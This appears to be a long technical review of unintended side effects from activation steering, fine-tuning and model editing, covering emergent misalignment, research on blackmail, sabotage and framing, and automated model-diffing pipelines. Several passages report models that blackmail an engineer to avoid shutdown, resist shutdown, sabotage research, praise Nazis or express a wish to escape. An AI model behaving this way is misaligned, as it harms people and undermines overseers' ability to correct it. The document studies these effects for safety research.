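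The figures for social behaviours are less certain than the rest. They come from about 110 prompts per behaviour, the models could write only 64 tokens per answer, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In earlier work, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on these behaviours, corrected for chance, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The cross-effect matrix

Siu and colleagues measured influence in both directions only among the five areas they steered. They didn't steer social behaviours or moral judgment, so we can't tell from their results whether changing those would affect refusals, for example. A fuller picture requires a cross-effect matrix, in which each row is a steered behaviour and each column is a measured one, with the same behaviours in both. Ong, Sim and colleagues built one each for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*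 (August 2026).

Their list has 67 behaviours from seven areas of use, including coding, tutoring, customer support and safety. Examples are asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, making the smallest possible change to a program, and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they took the average difference in activations over about 50 pairs of prompts and added the resulting vector at one middle layer. A vector qualified only if it significantly changed its own behaviour in the intended direction. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model qualified, and the remaining behaviours were used only to measure the effects of those vectors.

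A side effect can appear only if the prompts allow the affected behaviour to occur. Requests for recipes, for example, can't reveal a change in refusals. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about documents, messages from upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

They also set a separate range of strengths for each vector, because steering too strongly degrades text in ways that have little to do with the behaviour. They chose the widest range in which no response became too repetitive or rose more than 20 percent in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses at each of five strengths within the range, giving 20 responses per prompt and 1,920 per vector.

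Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns a probability of 50% to 2 and 50% to 3, the score is 2.5.

For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores s at the different strengths α. Its slope is

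slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) · s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone steers a model towards thoroughness and measures how often it admits uncertainty. The scores are 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 at strengths −1, 0 and 1. The top of the fraction is −2.0 + 0 + 2.6 = 0.6 and the bottom is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 0.3.

The cell contains the average slope over the 96 prompts. The range of strengths differs between vectors, so the researchers multiply each slope by the width of its range before comparing rows. In the example, the range is 2 wide, so the change is 0.6 points on the four-point scale.

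### Real effects and chance

A slope that varies a lot between prompts could be an accident of which prompts were used. Each cell therefore has a t statistic, the average slope divided by its standard error:

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

If the slopes in the example average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0, t is about 2.9, which would be unlikely if the true average were zero. But each Gemma matrix has 3,432 cells to test, so about 170 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that only about 5 percent of the cells declared significant should be false positives.

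They also steered with random vectors, which changed scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength. A typical significant side effect was about thirty times as large, but this control covered only six cells, so it is limited evidence. When they rebuilt the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, both versions ranked the cells similarly, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings.

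The judge's scores are a weaker part of the evidence. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models may misread a response in the same way when a person would not. One of the researchers also rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and met the team's standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours. Those four did not include taking initiative or giving examples, which appear in most of the strongest side effects.

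### Common side effects and one dominant pattern

Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model, or 33 to 50 percent of those tested. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for clear explanations of policies raised the model's initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering for detection of harmful intent affected nine.

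A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in each matrix. We can describe it by giving each steered behaviour one number and each measured behaviour another, then multiplying the two to predict their cell in the matrix. Suppose steering for initiative has the number 2, steering for minimal answers has −1.5, and giving examples has 0.4 as a measured behaviour. The model should then give more examples when steered for initiative (+0.8) and fewer when steered for minimal answers (−0.6).

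Overlap between the 67 definitions is unlikely to fully explain the pattern, because it should also produce the pattern in unsteered responses, where the main pattern accounts for only 9 to 10 percent of the variance. Response length explains at most 19 percent of the effects, so the pattern is not just a result of the judge giving longer answers higher scores.

Some significant cells reflect expected changes rather than failures of fidelity. Someone who asks for minimal answers should expect fewer examples, just as someone who changes Rome's country should expect the Colosseum's country to change too. Ong and colleagues checked pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary text and found that they were no more common among the significant cells than among all cells. This rules out strict contradictions as an explanation for the significant cells, but not looser connections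 such as the one between brevity and examples. The range of 33 to 50 percent therefore includes both unintended and expected changes.

For around half of the significant side effects, most of the change remains after the dominant pattern is removed. On the two Gemma models, effects on safety behaviours come mainly from this remainder, so a developer who watches only for longer or shorter answers could easily miss a change in refusals.

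Each cell is also an average over all six prompt sets. On Gemma-3-4B, differences in an effect between prompt sets reproduced poorly, with a correlation of only 0.28 between halves of the data. The matrix is a reasonable guide to a vector's overall effects, but not to its effects on one kind of prompt, such as coding requests.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Developers commonly look for side effects by comparing steering vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

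cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Comparing the steering vectors for two behaviours sometimes predicts whether steering one will change the other. A vector for helpfulness, for example, would be considered safe to use if it had little in common with the vector for refusal. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality traits, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60. As the correlation suggested, steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, although this effect was only 18 percent as large as the effect on nervousness. But this was one pair, and the researchers chose it because its vectors were related.

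The effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B often differs from the effect of steering B on A. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. A stricter test that required both effects to hold up confirmed 174 of the 182 opposite-sign pairs with enough data. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer mentions what is unknown, while a model that keeps stressing its doubts covers fewer points.

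Cosine similarity can't represent asymmetric effects between behaviours, because cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a). Suppose steering A changes B by +0.4 and steering B changes A by −0.3. Any symmetric measure predicts the same number for both effects, so it gets at least one sign wrong. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is +0.05, which is far from both.

In practice, cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. On behaviours held out from the fitting, it explained at most 19 percent of the variance in side effects, and on Gemma-3-12B less than 1 percent. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23 percent. The symmetric part of each side-effect matrix contains roughly 60 to 65 percent of the matrix's total squared size, so a symmetric measure could do considerably better. The best version also differed between models, and identifying it required measuring the matrix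 first.

The common safety check, which measures a vector's similarity to the refusal vector, also failed. This similarity had no positive correlation with the vector's measured effect on refusals in any of the three models, so a low similarity is no evidence that a vector won't affect refusals.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. For each model, they start with 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses, the judge's scores, and the activations at the layer where steering would happen and at a second layer, four or five layers later. From these data they fit a linear probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation, and a matrix W, the propagation map, which predicts the later activation from the earlier one.

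To forecast how steering behaviour i will affect behaviour j, they pass the steering vector through the map and compare the result with the probe:

forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

In a two-dimensional example, the steering vector for one behaviour is v = (1, 0) and the probe for a second behaviour is r = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, which suggests that steering the first behaviour will decrease the second. If the map, which accounts for what the intervening layers do to the vector, turns v into (0.5, 1), the dot product becomes −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the forecast is an increase. Forecasting how steering the second behaviour affects the first would use the second behaviour's vector and the first behaviour's probe, so the two forecasts can have different signs.

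In the main test, the researchers forecast a whole row of the matrix for a vector whose effects the method had not seen. They scored the forecasts only on the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
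| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The map beats cosine similarity in every model, but its predictions are still far less accurate than the noise in the measurements allows. If a measured matrix is already available, looking up the nearest vector in it gives better predictions.

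### Direction, size and missed effects

The forecast is most useful for telling whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the 10 percent of cells with the largest predicted effects, Ong and colleagues found that the predicted direction was right in 68 to 78 percent, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50 to 58 percent.

Cosine similarity comes closer to the new method here than in the table. It predicted the right direction in 66 to 75 percent of the cells it flagged, and on cells where both methods could make a forecast, the difference between them was not distinguishable from zero in any of the models. The new method has a clearer advantage in how many behaviours it can cover. Cosine similarity needs a working steering vector for the affected behaviour as well as the steered one, while the new method needs only a probe for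 the affected behaviour, so it can include behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

The method misses most large effects. The cells it flagged included only 18 to 23 percent of the largest tenth of measured effects, although it got the direction right for at least 90 percent of those it caught. A flag is a good reason to test a behaviour, but unflagged behaviours are worth testing too.

Some behaviours move easily whatever the developer steers. The behaviour being measured explains 34 to 49 percent of the variance in the size of effects, compared with 5 to 15 percent for the choice of steering vector. Ranking behaviours by how much they moved under other vectors therefore finds the large effects better than the forecast does. Of the top five behaviours in this ranking, 42 to 54 percent were among the most affected, compared with 25 to 34 percent for the forecast. But the ranking requires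 a matrix of measured effects.

Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When the researchers replaced the map's prediction with the actual shift in activations caused by steering, the rank correlation rose to 0.447 on Gemma-3-12B but fell slightly on the other two models. When they instead refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation rose to 0.65–0.70. The shift therefore contains much of the information needed to predict side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text extract it poorly, probably because steering can produce activations that ordinary text does not.

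### What a forecast saves

Building a full matrix took about 128,000 steered responses per model, each scored on 67 behaviours. At the reported rates, that comes to roughly 180 to 210 hours on a single GPU. The forecast needs between a hundredth and a sixtieth as many responses, all unsteered.

Forecasting saves no work for a developer with only one vector to check. Once the range of strengths is known, measuring a single row directly takes 1,920 responses, about as many as the forecast needs for its training data, and is far more accurate. Forecasting is worthwhile when a developer has dozens of candidate vectors to compare, because the same probes and map work for all of them. The developer can then discard the least promising candidates and measure the rest.

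## Fine-tuning that changes more or less than it was meant to

Fine-tuning examples show what a developer wants in only some situations, so it can be unclear what counts as a side effect. Suppose a hospital trains a model on a thousand conversations in which the model declines to diagnose patients, but nobody has decided whether it should still explain rashes to a medical student or become more cautious about legal questions. Until someone decides, a change in either behaviour doesn't belong to the target set, the consequence set or the preservation set.

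How far a model should generalise from fine-tuning examples depends on the purpose of the training. Training on examples of a company's house style should change only the model's style, but training on examples of honesty should also make the model honest in situations the examples don't cover. Fine-tuning can therefore fail by changing too much or too little, and there is good evidence of both.

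### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code and were not told about the flaws. After training on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts and extends the original study.

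Most later work uses eight open-ended test questions from that study, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20 percent of answers to these questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent for a set of 48 questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers registered the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards, because the answers to them showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how far the behaviour had spread.

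Two control sets help to identify the feature of the data that caused the spread.

| Training set | User's request | Model's answer | Broad misalignment on the standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | an ordinary coding task | insecure code, no warning | yes |
| Secure | the same tasks | secure code | no |
| Educational | insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | the same insecure code | no |

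The secure set rules out training on code as the cause, and the educational set rules out the flawed code by itself. That leaves giving flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request provides a reason for the code other than malicious intent, while the insecure set provides no such reason.

Dubiński and colleagues have since found that training on the educational set can also cause misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on it and put the usual questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. On average, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the message. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. In GPT-4o, the rate with the message was only 0.3 percent. In GPT-4.1, at least, the legitimate request in the training data seems to have limited the misalignment to prompts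 like those in training instead of preventing it.

### Other data and other models

Many kinds of training data besides insecure code can cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these areas caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct ones did not. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. Broad misalignment also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

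Training on insecure code produces this effect in only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code. Because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, they counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this criterion in each of two training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested, but these were also large.

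The code data may partly explain the low count. Wang and colleagues found less misalignment from code than from bad advice, possibly because models trained on code often answer with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned. Other researchers have used different data to produce emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters.

In the models that did become misaligned, the misalignment spread late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, they had learned 93 percent of the insecure coding task on average. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 training steps. A developer who stops training early could therefore avoid much of the misalignment.

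It is less clear how easily further training reverses the effect. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an equally quick recovery that depended largely on the lengths of the training responses. When the lengths were matched, training could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. Fast recovery in one experiment may therefore reflect an incidental difference between two datasets.

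### Why the general change is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained only on bad medical advice tends to become broadly misaligned, when it could learn just to give bad medical advice. To produce a model with only the narrow behaviour for comparison, they penalised KL divergence from the original model during training, which suppressed the spread. According to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues' summary of the work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the broadly misaligned solution needed a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one and was more stable. After only a little further training without the penalty, the narrow model became broadly misaligned too.

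A toy model shows how the size of the change can matter. Suppose an answer's harmfulness is g for any question, plus m if the question is medical, and both numbers start at zero. The training examples are all medical and call for a harmfulness of 2, so they require only that

g + m = 2

The narrow solution is g = 0 and m = 2, a change of size √(0² + 2²) = 2. The smallest change that fits the examples is g = m = 1, with size √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. This smaller change raises the harmfulness of every non-medical answer from 0 to 1, although fitting the examples doesn't require that. Training that favours small changes will therefore spread the harmful behaviour beyond medicine unless something penalises changes there.

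The toy model assumes that a single number controls harmfulness in general. It doesn't explain why a real model should have anything so convenient.

Changing the course of training doesn't seem to be enough to get the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but gave clearly better answers elsewhere. This result covers one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have ended near the same solution.

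### Training that changes too little

Fine-tuning can also change less than intended when developers want a model to behave well everywhere. In one set of tests at Anthropic, a model acts as an agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop doing this. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions over three such tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

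| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the rate in the second row fell by only a third, even though the model turned down an opportunity very like those in the tests in all of the roughly 10,000 training examples. For the third row, the researchers added instructions about ethics and openness while generating the answers, then removed those instructions before training. These answers discussed why an action was wrong instead of just avoiding it.

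The advice data differ more from the tests because the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without using tools or acting. Training on these data matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also did better on a broader automated assessment, where training on dilemmas close to the tests had not reduced misalignment. The assessment result matters more for fidelity, because a developer who looked only at the three tests would have thought both methods had worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

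Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. Their experiments support this, but they don't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the answers' general quality. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, so the switch to advice achieved little by itself. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, but it could also have changed much else in the answers.

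The problem remains despite these methods. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Behaviour on unrelated questions

Fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, but the most direct way to measure how far its effects spread is to ask the model about other subjects. This requires deciding which questions count as unrelated. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) assign each of their 3,202 test items to one of 15 subjects and leave out those whose subject matches the model's training data. For example, a request for malware doesn't count as unrelated for a model trained on insecure code. They then compare each model with its original version on eight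 behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and measure capability separately so that they don't mistake incompetence for misalignment. Twelve of their thirteen training sets have a control with the same prompts and harmless answers.

Among eight open models, some had quite different profiles despite having nearly the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions. Raedler and colleagues found the same masking with steering. Earlier work had informally noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommended harmful actions. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences between profiles could come from chance in training.

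Even broad tests can miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, and its score on the TruthfulQA benchmark didn't fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of answers were misaligned.

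The contrast was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions, but the rate was 25 percent when an instruction asked for answers as a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better. The rate with that instruction was then 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without it. Tests for spread therefore need some prompts that share a topic or format with the training data, even if the question is unrelated.

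### KL divergence and forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call forgetting. Benchmarks can measure this only for the abilities they test. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore propose a predictor that doesn't need a list of earlier abilities, the average KL(original‖fine-tuned) over prompts from the new task. They claim that among models that have learned the task equally well, those with the lowest average KL will have forgotten least.

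They first tested this on a small network trained to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so many perfect solutions existed at different distances from the original network. After further training on digits alone, the divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network had forgotten about clothing. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would require the smallest divergence, and training on those labels caused the least forgetting. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers had changed the divergence deliberately.

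The relationship between divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks that included MMLU and a programming test. The divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning changed the model less than training on supplied answers did, and caused less forgetting.

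Later results are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and loss of other abilities, so divergence would account for about 27 percent of the variation in that loss if the relationship is linear. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence was correlated with more forgetting on one task, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another. Each of those correlations comes from only six models, so even their signs are uncertain.

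*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares two training methods. With evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, performance on an earlier task fell as the divergence on the new task grew. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, showed no such association. The divergence is thus a warning sign that is easy to measure and most useful for comparing similar training runs, but it can't replace tests of the abilities a developer wants to keep.

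Measuring a fine-tuned model's divergence from the original on the training prompts is a poor way to tell narrow changes from general ones. In the toy model of medical advice, the narrow and general solutions both give medical answers a harmfulness of 2, so they are equally far from the original on medical prompts and differ only on other prompts. Results from Kaczér and colleagues are consistent with this. Penalising divergence on the training examples prevented broad misalignment, but it also kept models from learning the narrow behaviour and hindered a harmless arithmetic task.

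### Whether an edit survives later training

An edit that works at first may not last, because other people often train the model further. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning. But that training was also meant to reduce harmful behaviour, so it wasn't a hard test of whether the benefits would last.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested ordinary training that had no such aim. In one experiment, they made models answer more briefly by building a steering direction into the weights. If d is the direction for brevity, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

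W′ = W + a · d dᵀ W

This scales the part of the matrix's output along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with d = (1, 0) and a = 0.5, an output of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3).

Each edited model was then trained in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions and answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly. The test consisted of 300 questions that invite long explanations, each with a request for a very brief summary. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

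| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The share of the effect that survived is

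preservation = (original length − length after training) / (original length − edited length)

For SOLAR after supervised training, this ratio is (126.5 − 128.2) / (126.5 − 72.1), or about −0.03, so the effect was gone. For Qwen it is 0.29, though the change was only about 10 tokens because its answers were already short. The three Llama models kept all of the effect or gave even shorter answers. The averages in the last row don't show how much the models differed.

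RLHF preserved the effect in every model, but didn't produce it by itself, since unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same training. Glass and colleagues report no matching control for brevity after supervised training, so supervised training itself may have shortened the answers of the two larger Llamas. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the results don't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better than supervised training.

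The edit stayed almost intact in the weights, even in SOLAR. In every model, further training restored at most 0.1 percent of the original strength along the brevity direction. The long answers must have returned in some other way, which the researchers did not trace. Checking that an edit is still in the weights is therefore no substitute for testing the behaviour again. Glass and colleagues recommend steering the model while it runs, where possible, instead of editing the weights, because developers can then recompute the vector after each round of training.

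## Searching for side effects that no test was written for

A benchmark can detect only the side effects it was designed to test for. The cross-effect matrix covers 67 behaviours, so it can't detect a change in any other. Emergent misalignment is a good example of a side effect that is easy to miss, because training a model on coding exercises gives no reason to ask for its opinion of Nazis.

KL divergence can detect a change without such a list, but it doesn't show what changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used it to locate the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and found mostly formatting differences.

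Reading the training data carefully doesn't reliably reveal the side effects that tests miss. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, in models trained on them. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers picked out the behaviour 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose side effects were hard to spot, so side effects should be easier to spot in ordinary data. But real training data can also have unnoticed side effects. The paper cites a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

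### From paired answers to a tested description

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that compares an original model with an edited one and describes in plain English how they differ. The pipeline starts from the models' answers instead of a list of behaviours.

The method begins by grouping prompts by meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors. Pope and colleagues sorted the 817 questions of TruthfulQA into 15 groups this way, and the 23,679 prompts of BOLD into 50. BOLD's prompts are openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. A third dataset, Persona, already has 135 groups. Each contains 1,000 statements related to one trait, such as agreeableness, and the model is asked whether it would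 say them.

Both models then answer the same prompts, so a difference between their answers can't come from the topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes, in at most about 100 words, how the two sets differ. It is instructed to focus more on content than style.

The description is only a guess, and language models readily find patterns in 40 short texts. A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, therefore acts as a blind judge. It receives the description and one new answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The new answers respond to prompts that GPT-5 did not see.

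Pope and colleagues summarise the ratings by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the edited one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two original answers get ratings of 80 and 60, and two edited answers get 70 and 30. The original answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs (all except 60 against 70), so the AUC is 0.75. A useless description gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

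The pipeline then corrects for the number of tests by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each collection of prompts, as Ong and colleagues did for their matrix. GPT-5 sorts the descriptions that remain significant into themes, but no statistical test checks the themes. Language model fees come to about nine cents per description.

### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline finds a known change by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model given an extra instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. They used 36 personas, including a Hindu, a narcissist and someone interested in mathematics. For each persona, they looked only at the 35 groups of prompts about other traits. They repeated the whole test four times.

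One of these prompts asked whether the model would call same-gender attraction natural. The ordinary model cited current science. The copy with the Hindu persona discussed the Vedas and dharma, and GPT-5's description mentioned a Hindu perspective although the prompt had nothing to do with religion.

The pipeline recovered the persona in every run, meaning at least one of the 35 groups produced a tested description that matched it. On average, 65 percent of the groups did. Another language model judged whether descriptions matched, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

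The results varied widely around the average. The wish to influence the world appeared in 88 percent of groups, support for gun rights in 46 percent, and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10 percent. Pope and colleagues think the model was reluctant to play the role of someone who opposes LGBTQ rights, while support for gun rights came up only when a prompt touched on related ideas.

The test was also fairly easy. Pope and colleagues had chosen personas that show up readily in open-ended text, and an instruction to play a character changes nearly every answer. The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94 on their own group of prompts, far higher than was typical for the real edits the researchers examined next.

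### Reasoning, ten edited facts and Harry Potter

The three real edits differed greatly in scope. For reasoning distillation, developers had trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, Pope and colleagues used ROME to insert ten facts into Llama 3 8B. For unlearning, they used a published version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the blind test, averaged over three runs, and their mean AUC.

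| Edit | Persona (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (AUC 0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step and kept to the subject. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently, and spoke more favourably of human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these attitudes from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning. That seems plausible, but the original Llama had not been trained as an assistant, so training on almost any well-behaved answers might have had a similar effect. The distilled model also occasionally adopted the Chinese government's framing of political topics, which was a less welcome change.

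Editing ten facts had the strangest side effects. One edit changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another placed a different man's death in Tajikistan. Afterwards, the model wrote about the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, and described entertainers as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards. This looks like a broader form of the "loud facts" that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found by hand, since these prompts didn't mention the edited subjects. The model also turned ordinary statements into psychological questionnaires, perhaps because the edits used a question-and-answer format.

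The standard scores barely reflected this. The edits succeeded 98 percent of the time, and accuracy on neighbouring facts averaged 80 percent. Scores from Persona's own method, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", changed by only about 0.015 on average.

Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model was more willing to endorse dominance, harm and deception. This is their most alarming finding, but it has some of the weakest support. The descriptions of a greater readiness to deceive and of wanting to escape from a restricted test environment each have an AUC of 0.58, and the one about escaping does no better than chance on other groups of prompts. By comparison, the description of entertainers as political figures reaches 0.88.

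The unlearned model showed no detectable change on Persona. On BOLD, it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the descriptions mentions Harry Potter, so forgetting one set of names seems to have slightly weakened the model's recall of other names.

### Guarding against false alarms

The blind test is the main protection against invented differences. If two models answer in the same way, no judge can tell their answers apart on new prompts, however persuasive the description. The lack of findings for unlearning on Persona suggests that the protection works. The results were also stable across runs, which accounted for only 0.02 percent of the variation in AUC.

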